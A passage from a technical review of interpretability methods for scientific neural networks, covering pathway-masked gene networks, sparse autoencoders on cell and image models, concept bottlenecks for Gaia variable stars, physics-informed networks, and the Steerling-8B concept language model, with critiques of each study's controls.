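Fortelny and Bock's controls allow a better test of interpretability than the gene rankings do, because the hidden units keep their protein names after shuffling. They could therefore check whether the units with the highest importance scores were known regulators of the T cell receptor. With raw scores, the shuffled networks did about as well as the real one. The real network was among the strongest only after they corrected the scores for its structure. Some shuffled networks still matched it, but their wiring was notably similar to its own.

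The correction uses artificial data in which every input predicts the answer equally well, the same kind of data Esser-Skala and Fortelny later used to test P-NET. Fortelny and Bock trained a small network on such data. Unit A was connected to two lower units and unit B to eight, and B scored higher. On the T cell data, they compared each unit's score with its score on artificial input, which removes the advantage of having many connections.

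The correction doesn't work for every protein. In the T cell network, the protein ZAP70 is next to the output, so it received the highest possible score on both the real and the artificial data, and comparing the two scores can't show whether it matters.

### Does another training run give the same answer?

Interpretations of pathway networks can also change between training runs. Suppose units A and B receive the same informative genes. The network can rely on either, and the random starting weights may decide which. When Fortelny and Bock trained a simulated network like this repeatedly, the two units' scores were correlated at −0.79 across runs, so A tended to look important when B did not.

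They largely fixed this with dropout, which switches off random units at each training step. Because A is sometimes missing, the network can't depend on it alone and learns to use both. The correlation between the two scores rose to 0.99. On the T cell data, switching off 10% of units raised the median correlation between runs from 0.737 to 0.912, while the AUROC fell only from 0.984 to 0.982.

More agreement between runs doesn't mean that the scores are closer to the biology. If the cell sends its signal only through protein A, but the database also links protein B to the same genes, dropout will encourage the network to spread importance across both. The scores are then reproducible partly because training spreads importance across all the routes the database allows.

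Dropout can also do more harm than it did on the T cells. In *Biologically Informed Deep Neural Networks for Multi-Omic Integration*, Avelar, Ou-Yang and colleagues (2026) trained 2,560 pathway autoencoders on breast cancer data, with dropout from 0% to 90%. An autoencoder learns by compressing its input and then rebuilding it. Each pathway had its own small encoder, which received only that pathway's genes. Dropout made results more consistent across runs, but too much could reduce predictive performance.

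Avelar and colleagues also had to handle pathway scores that changed direction between runs. An autoencoder is trained without labels, so nothing makes a higher score mean a more active pathway, and a score may rise with its genes' activity in one run and fall in the next. If a tumour scores 2 in one run and −2 in another, the average is 0, even though the runs may have found the same pattern. Avelar and colleagues therefore flipped the sign of any score that was negatively correlated with the same pathway's score in a reference run before averaging. Flipping makes the runs comparable, but someone still has to check which direction means "more active".

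Esser-Skala and Fortelny found that the importance of many units in P-NET changed when they trained it repeatedly. They found more extreme disagreement in DTox, a network that predicts whether chemicals are toxic. The correlation between the importance scores of two DTox runs ranged from −0.98 to 0.98. They reviewed 25 biology-inspired models and found only one whose developers had trained it repeatedly, and only one whose developers had compared its interpretations with those from shuffled labels.

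Esser-Skala and Fortelny correct P-NET's scores by subtracting the score each unit gets when the network trains on shuffled labels, which have no real relationship to the inputs. Suppose unit A scores 5 with the real labels and 4.5 with the shuffled ones, while unit B scores 3 and 0.5. A ranks first on the raw scores, but B ranks first after the correction, with 2.5 to A's 0.5. Before subtracting, they averaged each unit's scores over 51 networks and put both sets of scores on a common scale.

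Across all layers, P-NET's real scores had a correlation of 0.48 with scores from shuffled labels, which make prediction impossible, and 0.25 with scores from perfectly informative inputs, which make it easy. The shuffled-label scores were also similar in size to the real ones, even for some of the units that seemed most important.

To test whether the correction made interpretations more specific, they trained P-NET to predict metastasis in lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancer. Before correction, the importance scores for different cancers were similar, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.83. After correction, the correlations fell to between −0.02 and 0.47. Removing a shared bias should lower the correlations, but subtracting one noisy score from another also lowers them. Averaging over many networks reduces the noise from training, but not the noise from the limited number of patients.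 The corrected scores are more specific to each cancer, but showing that they are more accurate would require independent evidence, such as the laboratory experiments on MDM4.

### Do pathway units follow their pathways?

Gene perturbation experiments such as Perturb-seq can test the labels more directly. Researchers disable or otherwise perturb chosen genes in living cells, then measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. If a unit tracks a biological process, perturbing a gene in that process should usually change the unit's value.

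de la Fuente, Lehmann and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Causal Representation Learning for Biological Data in the Pathway Space*, used such experiments to build and test an encoder called SENA. Its first layer has a unit for each of several hundred biological processes, and a second layer combines them into a smaller set of factors. SENA uses the softened kind of mask described earlier, in which genes outside a process keep a small leftover weight. With a leftover weight of zero, the mask is strict.

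They tried several leftover weights on leukaemia cells and measured how well an autoencoder could rebuild the gene data. They also tried a variational autoencoder, which adds random noise to the representation. Errors in the table are in hundredths, and lower is better.

| Weight on genes outside the process | Error, plain autoencoder | Error, variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict mask) | 2.25 | 3.95 |
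| 0.001 | 1.55 | 3.97 |
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 3.97 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 3.97 |
| No mask | 1.35 | 3.95 |

In the plain autoencoder, the strict mask did much worse than no mask, but a mask with a leftover weight of just 0.01 did better than no mask. In the variational version, the mask made almost no difference. The errors there were so much higher in every row that something else was probably limiting the reconstruction.

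The full model predicts how cells respond when two genes change at once. With 105 factors, the strict mask raised prediction error modestly, by about 9% compared with no mask, while a leftover weight of 0.1 gave slightly lower error than no mask. On a second dataset, the masked model was competitive only with larger leftover weights.

To test the labels, de la Fuente and colleagues looked at 37 perturbed genes that were also among the encoder's inputs. For almost every gene, the processes that contain it changed more on average than the others did, and for two genes the average change was far more than 10 times as large. The units still responded to the right genes with leftover weights of 0.001 and 0.01. Encoders made sparse by a general penalty, without pathways, had no interpretable factors and rebuilt the data worse than even those with the strict mask.

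This comes closer to testing semantic faithfulness than a gene ranking does, but a mask makes the test easy to pass. If an experiment disables gene 7, the reading for gene 7 changes, and so does every unit that receives it. A unit connected to gene 7 and nine random genes would also tend to change more than a unit that doesn't receive gene 7. A mask of random gene sets would control for this, but a general sparsity penalty wouldn't, because its units have no assigned genes. Researchers could also hide the perturbed gene's reading from the encoder and check whether the unit still responds through the other genes in its process.

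Some of SENA's results can't be explained this way. In five of the six strongest pairings between a perturbed gene and a process, the gene isn't listed in the process, so much of the effect must have come through other genes. De la Fuente and colleagues see this as a sign that the encoder learned biology beyond its mask. They did not predict these pairings, though, and among hundreds of processes some will respond strongly for reasons that have little to do with their names.

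Leftover weights also make a unit's label less reliable than their size suggests. SENA takes 5,000 genes as input, and each process has fewer than 30. Suppose a process lists 10 genes, and every gene has a reading of 1 and a trained weight of 1. The listed genes contribute 10 to the unit. With a leftover weight of 0.1, the other 4,990 genes contribute 499. In practice, positive and negative contributions will partly cancel out, but a unit can still mostly reflect genes outside its process. With a leftover weight of 0.001, the outside genes would contribute about 5. Designers should therefore report how much of each unit's value comes from its listed genes, because the leftover weight alone doesn't show this.

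### Explaining a cell model afterwards

The post-hoc alternative starts from a model trained on cells without being given any pathways. Geneformer and scGPT are two such models, each trained on about 30 million cells. Kendiukhov (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on every layer of both in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*. To name a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which it was most active and checked whether any entry in five biological databases contained more of them than expected by chance.

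Between 29% and 59% of features matched at least one entry, depending on the layer and the model. The average was 52% for Geneformer and 31% for scGPT. Features often corresponded to familiar processes such as cell division or DNA repair, although nobody had given either model a list of pathways.

These matches show that the features group related genes, but not how much of that grouping the models learned. Genes in the same pathway tend to be active together, so many methods that group genes by their activity would match some database entries. Kendiukhov compared the features with the 50 main directions of variation in each layer of Geneformer. Only 14% of the features that lay close to one of those directions matched a database entry, so the sparse autoencoders found structure that this simpler method misses. A copy of Geneformer with random weights would be a more demanding control, given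 how well features from random language models scored in the earlier tests.

Kendiukhov also switched off 50 features one at a time to test whether Geneformer uses them. Switching off the typical feature changed the model's output 2.36 times as much for genes in the feature's matched database entry as for other genes. As with SENA's test, the design partly favors this result, because a feature is named for the genes on which it is most active, and switching it off has no direct effect where it was already inactive. In scGPT, the ratio was about 1, meaning no difference, but Kendiukhov had to replace the real gene measurements with a constant, so that test was probably too weak to find an effect.

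Kendiukhov also tested a harder question, whether Geneformer's features reflect which genes control which others. The test used experiments that had reduced the activity of 100 genes in leukaemia cells, including 48 transcription factors with known targets. The features responded to 92 of the 100 changes, but the responding features were enriched for the transcription factor's known targets in only 3 of the 48 cases (6%). Kendiukhov had set the threshold for success at 30%.

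The sparse autoencoder might have missed the regulation because it had been trained on only one type of cell, so Kendiukhov trained another on a mixture of tissues. This time 5 of 48 factors passed, up from three, but none of the original three passed again, which looks more like chance than improvement. Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer itself.

That conclusion is plausible but stronger than the test supports. The second autoencoder had the same design as the first, and the list of known targets is incomplete. On average, only two or three features responded to each change, which leaves few chances for a match. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) supports the conclusion with a separate study of the models' attention, the part that controls which genes influence one another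 inside the model. Simple scores for individual genes predicted the effects of perturbations with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.88, against 0.70 for links between genes taken from attention. Disabling the parts of attention that seemed to represent regulation did not make the models worse.

Matching features to databases can also miss things that an expert would recognise. Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on scGPT and a smaller model, scVI, using immune cells. To explain a feature, they took a cell that activated it and found the most similar cell that did not. They copied gene readings from the second cell into the first, one at a time, and recorded how much the feature changed. This identifies the genes that drive the feature, whereas comparing active and inactive cells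 would also pick out genes that only correlate with it.

An immunologist examined 20 features and 20 ordinary units from each model without knowing which were which, and found the features easier to interpret. Some corresponded to cell types, such as cytotoxic lymphocytes, that a mask made only from pathways would have no unit for. But for nearly half of the features, neither the immunologist nor an automated search of pathways found a meaning. That share is a rough estimate, since it comes from one expert and 20 features per model.

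### A test on the same cells

Fortelny and Bock came close to directly comparing the two approaches. On the same T cells, they compared their network with other machine-learning methods that predicted about equally well, and explained those methods afterwards by ranking their input genes. Only their network identified proteins from NF-κB and MAP kinase signalling, two systems that T cells are known to use. A protein can become more active without any change in its gene's activity, so ranking genes is a poor way to find such proteins.

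The comparison shows an advantage of having units for proteins that nobody measured. But the built-in network could use a database that links those proteins to the genes they influence, whereas a ranking of input genes could not. A fairer post-hoc baseline would take the most important genes from a black box and search the same database for proteins that control them.

SENA and Kendiukhov's study of Geneformer both used K562 leukaemia cells with perturbed genes, but their results are hard to compare because the tests were different. SENA's units had to respond to a change in a gene that they already received as an input, and they passed for almost every gene. Geneformer's features had to reflect the genes that a transcription factor controls, which is much harder, and they passed for 3 of 48. SENA might also do badly on the harder test.

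A fair test would compare both approaches on the same perturbed cells and question. Researchers would train one encoder with a pathway mask and another without, then fit a sparse autoencoder to the second. They would name the autoencoder's features using one set of cells and test the names from both approaches on another. For each transcription factor, they would write down in advance which named units should respond, and hide the factor's own measurement from both encoders.

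The mask would need a control that uses random gene sets with the same pathway sizes and the same number of pathways per gene, and the sparse autoencoder would need one that repeats the procedure on an encoder with random weights. Researchers should also include the simple average activity of the genes in each pathway as a baseline. If that average responds as reliably as the trained unit, the encoder adds nothing to the label. Researchers would have to repeat all of this over several training runs, with the direction of each unit aligned across runs.

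The scoring would also have to account for features without names. Suppose the masked encoder has 400 units, all named, and the sparse autoencoder has 400 features, 200 of them named. If 100 of the named ones in each model respond as predicted, the autoencoder's labels are right half the time and the masked encoder's only a quarter of the time, yet both give a biologist the same number of units that behave as expected. If random gene sets also produce 90 such units, knowledge of the pathways accounts for only about 10 of the masked encoder's 100.

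## What does building in physical quantities or equations buy, and what does it cost?

Physical quantities are easier to check than the activity of a biological pathway. For example, a pulsating star's period has an exact definition, and astronomers can measure it without any model. Physicists also have equations for how quantities change, which designers can build into training.

### Classifying stars from 12 quantities

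Gaia, a European space telescope, found 12.4 million sources that vary in brightness. Its standard software sorted about 10 million of them into 25 types with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and gives no reason for an individual classification. *Concept bottleneck models for interpretable variable star classification with Gaia DR3* (2026) tests a concept model on a simpler version of the task, with 18,000 stars split equally among six classes. The model is designed to classify each star from 12 named quantities, such as its period, its colour and the shape of its light curve (the graph of its brightness over time). The catalogue lacks one of these quantities for every star, so the model uses the other 11.

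The concept model was right 94.4% of the time. A random forest given the same quantities was right 99.8% of the time, and Shapley values can show how much each quantity contributed to its predictions. The study describes the 5.4-point gap as the accuracy given up to guarantee that every prediction depends only on named quantities.

That guarantee adds little here. The quantities come straight from Gaia's catalogue, so the model has nothing to encode, and its concept values match the catalogue automatically. The random forest also receives only those quantities, so its predictions can't depend on anything else either. An astronomer can change the period given to either model and see how the prediction changes. In exchange for the lost accuracy, we get a restriction on how the model combines the quantities, which is useful only if it makes the model easier to follow.

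The study also added heavy random noise to the quantities, which cut the concept model's accuracy to 62.6% and the forest's to 30.6%, so the concept model was more robust to bad measurements. Restoring the true values brought the concept model back to about 94%. Restoring the forest's inputs would bring back its original accuracy too, although the study says the forest has no such repair mechanism. The effects of correcting one quantity at a time are more informative. Correcting R31, which measures one way a light curve departs from a simple wave, regained 7.3 points, while correcting the period regained only 2.9.

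Even an exactly defined quantity can give a model information that its definition doesn't cover. The catalogue lacks R31 and two other shape measures for half of the stars. The study filled these gaps with constants, which revealed that a star belonged to one of the classes without shape measures. Replacing the constants with random but realistic values lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. R31 remained about as important as before, so the model was also using real information about the light curve.

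### Learning the quantities from light curves

The study also trained a full concept bottleneck, in which an encoder estimates the quantities from light curves. Its accuracy was 92.9%, but on only 2,500 stars, so this isn't directly comparable with the 94.4% above. Correcting every concept to its physical value recovered only 73.7% of the accuracy the model had lost.

If the learned values meant the same as the physical ones, full correction should have restored all of it. Suppose the encoder outputs 0.7 for stars with an R31 of 0.5, and the predictor has learned that 0.7 indicates a Cepheid. An astronomer who enters the correct value, 0.5, may then get the wrong class.

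The catalogue contains the physical values, so each label could be checked against them separately. The encoder's estimates explained 67% to 97% of the variation in period, colour, average brightness and amplitude, but only 25% to 45% for R31 and most of the other shape measures and statistics. An astronomer therefore has good reason to trust the "colour" unit more than the "R31" unit, even though R31 was the most valuable quantity to correct in the catalogue version.

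### Finding out why a model fails on another survey

The study then applied the models trained on Gaia's catalogue to stars from OGLE-IV, a ground-based survey.

| Test | Concept model | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Gaia | 94.4% | 99.8% |
| OGLE-IV, no further training | 17.5% | 43.8% |
| OGLE-IV, after further training on that survey | 53.3% | 96.3% |

Guessing would give 16.7%, and the concept model did little better because it put every OGLE star in the same class. To find out why, the study compared each quantity's distribution in the two surveys using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The period scored 0.07, so its distribution was much the same in both surveys. R31 scored 0.75, and a measure of how certain the period is scored 0.99.

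That last score is low because the two surveys use different formulas for values with the same name. Gaia's formula is 2 log₁₀(period / error), so a period of 0.5 days with an error of 0.0005 days gives 6. The other survey's is −log₁₀ of the probability that noise alone would produce the signal, so a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ gives 15. A model trained on one survey's values therefore doesn't work on the other's.

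This diagnosis is useful, but it doesn't require a concept model. The same comparison would work on the random forest's inputs, because they are the same quantities. Named concepts would offer a clearer advantage over a network that classifies raw light curves. The diagnosis also didn't lead to an easy fix. Replacing the three most shifted quantities with values derived from OGLE left accuracy at about 17%, and replacing all 12 with typical OGLE values for each class didn't help either. The concept model improved only with further training, and was still 43 points behind the forest afterwards.

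### Putting equations into the training loss

Equations restrict a model differently, by fixing how its quantities must relate to each other. Crossley, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable mechanistic operator recovery with biologically-informed neural networks*, studied this approach at the University of Oxford. They considered a density u, for example of cells, that varies with position x and time t according to

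∂u/∂t = ∂/∂x [D(u) ∂u/∂x − u V(u)] + u G(u).

D controls how fast the cells spread out, V how fast they drift in one direction, and G how fast they multiply. Researchers often know that these processes are present but not how each one depends on density. Crossley and colleagues therefore trained one network to fit u to the measurements and a separate network for each unknown function. The learned functions are the interpretable part, and they get their meaning from their places in the equation. The method has no encoder in the usual sense.

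The training loss is essentially

data loss + w × equation loss,

where the data loss measures how far the fitted density is from the measurements, and the equation loss measures how far the two sides of the equation are from being equal. In the simplest case, with a constant D and no drift or growth, the equation becomes ∂u/∂t = D × ∂²u/∂x². Suppose that at one point, the fitted density is rising at a rate of 0.2 and its curvature, ∂²u/∂x², is 0.4. The equation holds exactly if D is 0.5. If D is 0.9, the right side is 0.36, so the squared error is 0.16², or about 0.026. With w = 1, training has a clear reason to correct D. With w = 0.0001, the error adds less than 0.000003 to the loss, and training can almost ignore it.

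Crossley and colleagues tested the method on simulated data from five equations of this type, mostly with 71 positions, seven to nine points in time and added noise. For an equation in which spreading depends on density, the results were best with w between about 0.1 and 1. With w = 0.0001, the network fitted the measurements closely but learned the wrong D. With w = 1,000, training put so much weight on satisfying the equation that the network fitted the measurements badly and so learned the wrong D.

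Larger networks didn't reliably help. With noisy data, a larger network for u tended to fit the noise and gave less consistent estimates of D, because a small wiggle in the fitted density can greatly change its curvature. In the example above, if noise raised the curvature from 0.4 to 0.8, the best value of D would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. More measurements improved the estimates, but only for the range of densities the data covered.

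A good fit to the data is therefore weak evidence that the learned functions are right. A better test is to put the functions back into the equation, solve it forward from the starting density, and compare the result with the measurements. If the fit is good but the forward prediction is poor, the network has fitted the data without learning the right mechanism. When the true functions are unknown, Crossley and colleagues also recommend training the network several times and checking that the learned functions agree across runs.

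Even after these checks, different combinations of functions may fit the data almost equally well. If the density at one place is rising at 0.3, for example, spreading might account for all of the rise, or spreading might add 0.1 and growth 0.2. Measurements taken where the cells are evenly spaced can separate the two, because spreading has no effect there and any change must come from growth.

Crossley and colleagues always told the network which of the three processes were present, and their data followed the equation, but real cells may not follow it. If the equation left out drift, for instance, the networks for spreading and growth might absorb some of drift's effect. Those networks' labels would then be wrong in much the same way as a leaky concept's label.

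Researchers use the name "biologically-informed neural network" both for this method and for pathway-masked networks such as P-NET. Crossley and colleagues even cite P-NET as an earlier application to equations of this kind, although it contains no differential equation. Results for one kind of network aren't evidence about the other, so Caranzano and colleagues' finding that random pathways work as well as real ones doesn't show whether equations help.

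### Starting with very little physics

Other researchers have given an encoder few assumptions and looked for physics in what it learned. Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018) built an early example, SciNet, in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*. Its encoder compresses observations into a few numbers without preset meanings, and a second network uses them to answer questions, such as where a pendulum will be at a later time.

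In the best-known test, SciNet received simulated angles of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict later angles. Its two internal numbers were combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. A list of concepts written by an astronomer before Copernicus would probably have contained only angles seen from Earth.

SciNet had some help, because Iten and colleagues simulated circular orbits and allowed the internal numbers to change only by a constant amount at each step. Seen from the Sun, Earth moves about 6.9 degrees a week and Mars about 3.7, so their angles satisfy this rule. Mars's angle seen from Earth doesn't, because Mars appears to speed up, slow down and sometimes move backwards. The rule therefore favours angles measured from the Sun, but it can't separate the two planets, because the sum of their angles also rises steadily, by about 10.6 degrees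 a week. So SciNet found combinations of the angles rather than the individual angles.

*Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) repeats the test with a network that learns how the internal numbers change. The network also found combinations of the two angles and learned that they change at a constant rate.

SciNet can be informative even when nobody has a hypothesis about what its internal numbers mean. On simulated measurements of a quantum system, its errors dropped sharply once it had two internal numbers for one quantum bit, or six for a pair, which is how many quantities physicists need to describe those systems. But to find out what the internal numbers represented in the planetary test, Iten and colleagues had to compare them with angles they already knew.

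Later work on orbits shows how much a small assumption can matter. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the positions of planets. Its predictions were accurate even for solar systems it hadn't been trained on. But when they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the data.

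Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause. One problem was that the original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and initially treated neighbouring bins as unrelated. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and then varied how many past positions the model could use. They trained linear probes to read two kinds of quantity from its representation:

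| Past positions available | Shape of the orbit (R²) | Gravitational force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

With a long history, a model can fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. With only two positions, it has to work out the next step from the current motion and the pull of gravity, which is closer to Newton's approach. For a short time step Δt,

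next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt².

If a planet's coordinate goes from 1.0 to 1.1, it would reach 1.2 without gravity. If gravity contributes −0.02, it reaches 1.18.

Restricting the model to two positions made force easier to read but made long-range predictions less accurate, because fitting a whole orbit is less sensitive to noise than using two positions. As with any probe, these scores don't show which calculation the model uses, and training a probe for force requires already knowing about force.

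### Finding features in scientific images

Sparse autoencoders suit this kind of search because they don't need a list of concepts in advance. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders could recover things biologists already knew. They trained them on representations of 56,300 fish photographs from DINOv3, a general-purpose image encoder. Without labels for body parts, the method found features that matched seven of ten annotated parts at least moderately well. It did worse on parts that took up little of the images, which is a concern for anyone hoping to discover something rare.

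They also studied pairs of butterfly subspecies that have evolved to look almost identical. To find features that distinguish them, they scored each one by

selectivity = 2 × |P − 0.5|,

where P is the chance that the feature is more active on a random image of one subspecies than on a random image of the other. If P is 0.9, selectivity is 0.8. In all three pairs, the highest-scoring feature matched a trait that experts already use, such as the fringe of the hindwing or the position of a red patch. Between 60% and 100% of the top five did so. A fixed list of general body parts would have missed these details, but an expert's list would not, and Beattie and colleagues do not claim to have discovered a new trait.

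Galaxy images give a clearer example of features missing from an existing list. Galaxy Zoo volunteers classify galaxies by answering a fixed set of questions about their shape. Wu and Walmsley (2025), in *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology*, applied a sparse autoencoder to a network trained on those answers, using images from the Euclid space telescope. The questions didn't cover some of the features it found, including dust lanes in edge-on galaxies, and elliptical galaxies with bluer companions. So training an encoder on a fixed list of answers doesn't limit its representation to that list.

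A feature that doesn't match the list may also be uninteresting. Wu and Walmsley trained another encoder without labels by having it fill in missing parts of images. They found that many of its features responded to imaging faults such as saturated stars, and that others remained hard to interpret.

The strongest candidate for a new finding comes from medicine. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on representations of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results. They then tested whether each of 4,285 features predicted each of 141 diagnoses made one to four years after the scan. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, about 30,000 of these 604,185 pairs could have passed by chance, so they divided the threshold by the number of pairs. Even so, 4,463 associations involving 397 features passed, and about 74% of the associations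 appeared again in patients from another site.

One image feature, I87, was associated with 96 of the 141 diagnoses, and 93 of those associations appeared again at that site. It seems to reflect a pattern around the liver and bile ducts. It was most common in patients who had had their gallbladder removed, but neither gallbladder removal nor known liver disease fully explained the associations. After Holland and colleagues adjusted for factors such as age, smoking and other features, 52 of the 96 remained. They also found that radiologists' reports did not consistently mention nearly half of the image features associated with later illness. One of these showed severely swollen, fluid-filled bowel loops and predicted sepsis, so people can recognise some of what the reports leave out if they look for it.

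These results are good evidence that the scans contain useful information that the reports omit, but weaker evidence that I87 is a single biological property, since some of the features combined several findings. All the patients had needed an abdominal scan, so the associations may differ in healthier people. Diagnosis codes can also be late or missing, so some "future" illnesses may already have been present. A concept bottleneck built from the radiologists' usual terms would have had no unit for I87, but a doctor told that I87 is high still doesn't know what to look for on the scan.

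## Can concepts be built into a large language model?

Koh and colleagues needed only ten concepts to grade knee X-rays. A language model has to handle almost any subject people write about, so its concept list must be thousands of times longer, and experts could never label enough text by hand. Guide Labs addressed this with Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights and more than 33,000 named concepts, such as "gradient descent", "state elections" and "Mediterranean cuisine". Researchers at other organisations leave the language model unchanged and train a second model to describe its representations in plain English.

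### Labelling a trillion tokens

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Madsen and colleagues built a pipeline called Atlas to label large numbers of tokens with concepts. It divides documents into chunks, tags each chunk with topics and merges the tags into a concept library. It then trains an annotator model to apply the library to more text. Atlas labelled more than a trillion tokens of web pages, scientific writing and code.

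The labels show only that a concept appears somewhere in a chunk. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, explain how a model can learn from such coarse labels. For each token, the model estimates the probability p that the token expresses a concept. It then works out the probability that at least one token in the chunk does:

P = 1 − Π (1 − p),

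where Π means multiplying over all the tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5 for "legal", the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.82. When the chunk has the label "legal", training pushes this towards 1. It might do so by raising the probability for "judge", but raising it for a comma would work too, because the label doesn't show which token is responsible.

Madsen and colleagues also studied whether people can interpret the library's concepts. This study tests the vocabulary, while the evidence on whether each variable matches its name comes from the annotator's labels. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the model detects known concepts in new text with an AUROC of 0.962.

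That is a good score, but most of the 33,000 concepts must be rare, and rare concepts are hard to detect without false alarms. If a concept appears in 100 of a million chunks, a detector with about this AUROC might find 80 of them but also wrongly flag 5% of the rest, or about 50,000 chunks.

### Splitting each token's score

An ordinary language model computes a representation h and uses it to score every token it could output. Steerling has an extra layer, the concept module, just before this last step. The module estimates how active each known concept is and multiplies that activity by the concept's embedding, a learned list of numbers. The sum of the results is k̂. The module does the same for about 100,000 "discovered" concepts, which it learns without labels, to get û. A residual, ε, holds whatever is left. The score of a token y is then

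w · k̂ + w · û + w · ε,

where w is the list of weights for that token. This is the sum behind the earlier example of the word "goal", in which switching off a concept lowered the score by exactly what it had contributed.

Training combines several losses. In Ismail and colleagues' version, one loss trains the model to predict tokens and another trains it to match the concept labels. A third penalises correlation between the known and discovered parts, which discourages the model from storing "legal" in both. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found with digits that uncorrelated variables can still carry information about each other. A fourth loss trains the discovered concepts to reconstruct what remains of h after subtracting the labelled ones.

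That earlier version had no residual, so every prediction had to pass through the concepts. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes how the released model subtracts the concept information from the representation to get a residual, then adds the concept information back. If the subtraction is exact, the three parts add up to the original h, and the model can use everything that an ordinary model could. In that case, only the training losses encourage it to rely on concepts, whereas the knee model could predict only from its concepts.

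According to Guide Labs, the concept module supplies over 84% of the contribution to token scores on held-out text, and the residual supplies the remaining less than 16%. But the 84% includes both known and discovered concepts. The share that doesn't come from known concepts therefore includes the discovered concepts as well as the residual, and it could be large. If known and discovered concepts contributed equally, it would be about 58%.

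After training, someone still has to work out what the discovered concepts mean. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* argues that post-hoc methods are subject to much the same ambiguity that Locatello and colleagues found in unsupervised learning. This ambiguity also affects Steerling's discovered concepts, though the training losses rule out some ways to split the representation.

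Guide Labs also found that deleting the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This shows that the model mostly uses the concept module but is weak evidence that the concepts match their names. As with post-hoc concept bottlenecks, even arbitrary directions can reproduce almost any representation if there are enough of them, and Steerling has more than 130,000. A useful control would be to train a small model with shuffled concept labels and see whether its concept module also supplies about 84%.

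### What happened as the models grew

To test how much the module worsens prediction, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without it across a roughly 1,000-fold range of computation. They did this for ordinary language models, which predict one token after another, and for diffusion models like Steerling, which learn to fill in masked tokens. Models with the module had a slightly higher prediction loss, and the gap did not grow with scale. Fits to the smaller models also predicted Steerling's final loss to within 0.11 nats, a difference of about 12% in the probability it typically gives the right token.

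A small fixed gap in loss can still take much more computation to close, because loss falls slowly as computation increases. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation, and the module raises loss by 1%, making up the difference would take 1.01²⁰ = 1.22 times as much computation. This 22% increase would be the same at every scale, so the result supports Guide Labs' claim that the overhead doesn't compound, but not that it is negligible.

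The full-size model is compared with other developers' models. The last column of this table leaves out GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Training compute | Average of seven benchmarks | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 60.4 |
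| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 61.9 |

Madsen and colleagues say that Steerling comes within about 10% of these models on average. That is roughly right, since the other six average 57.8, but Steerling trails OLMo 2 by almost 16 points. Its lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K, where it scored 44.4 against their 13.1 and 17.4. The teams used different training data, so we can't tell from the table how much the concept module itself lowers the scores. All the models compared are small and far behind the best current models.

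Guide Labs also tracked four measures of interpretability:

- *Detection error* measures how often the module disagrees with the concept labels.
- *Entanglement* measures how much the known and discovered parts overlap.
- *Concept share* is the part of each prediction that comes from the concept module.
- *Alignment* measures whether the tokens that a concept makes more likely fit its name. "Mediterranean cuisine", for example, should favour words like "olive".

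All four measures improved with scale. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the effect of model size from that of training data. Increasing model size mainly reduced detection error and entanglement, while adding data mainly improved alignment. Formulas that treated size and data separately explained 62% to 94% of the variation between models, compared with 49% to 75% for formulas based on total computation alone.

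The earlier results were less favourable. Ismail and colleagues found that concept detection stayed flat as models grew, although they measured it differently and their design had no residual. A concept's label implies both which words the concept promotes and which passages activate it, but alignment measures only the first.

All four measures are Guide Labs' own, and they apply to a module that ordinary models don't have, so they can't show whether Steerling is more interpretable than an ordinary model with a good post-hoc explanation. Guide Labs had also trained matching models without the module. It could have fitted sparse autoencoders to those models and run the same test on both kinds, but its published summary of the results includes no such comparison.

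### An outside test of Steerling's concepts

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing Steerling's concepts could correct its medical mistakes. They gave Steerling 400 short patient cases, and it recognised 51 of the 144 that needed urgent action. For each case, they picked the 20 concepts most associated with that kind of emergency and changed their values.

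On the cases written by a doctor, the best of the main settings corrected 17 of the 85 emergencies that Steerling had missed but lost 25 of the 47 it had caught. Oddly, this setting switched the emergency concepts off. Switching off random concepts instead corrected 26 and lost 29, which was not significantly different.

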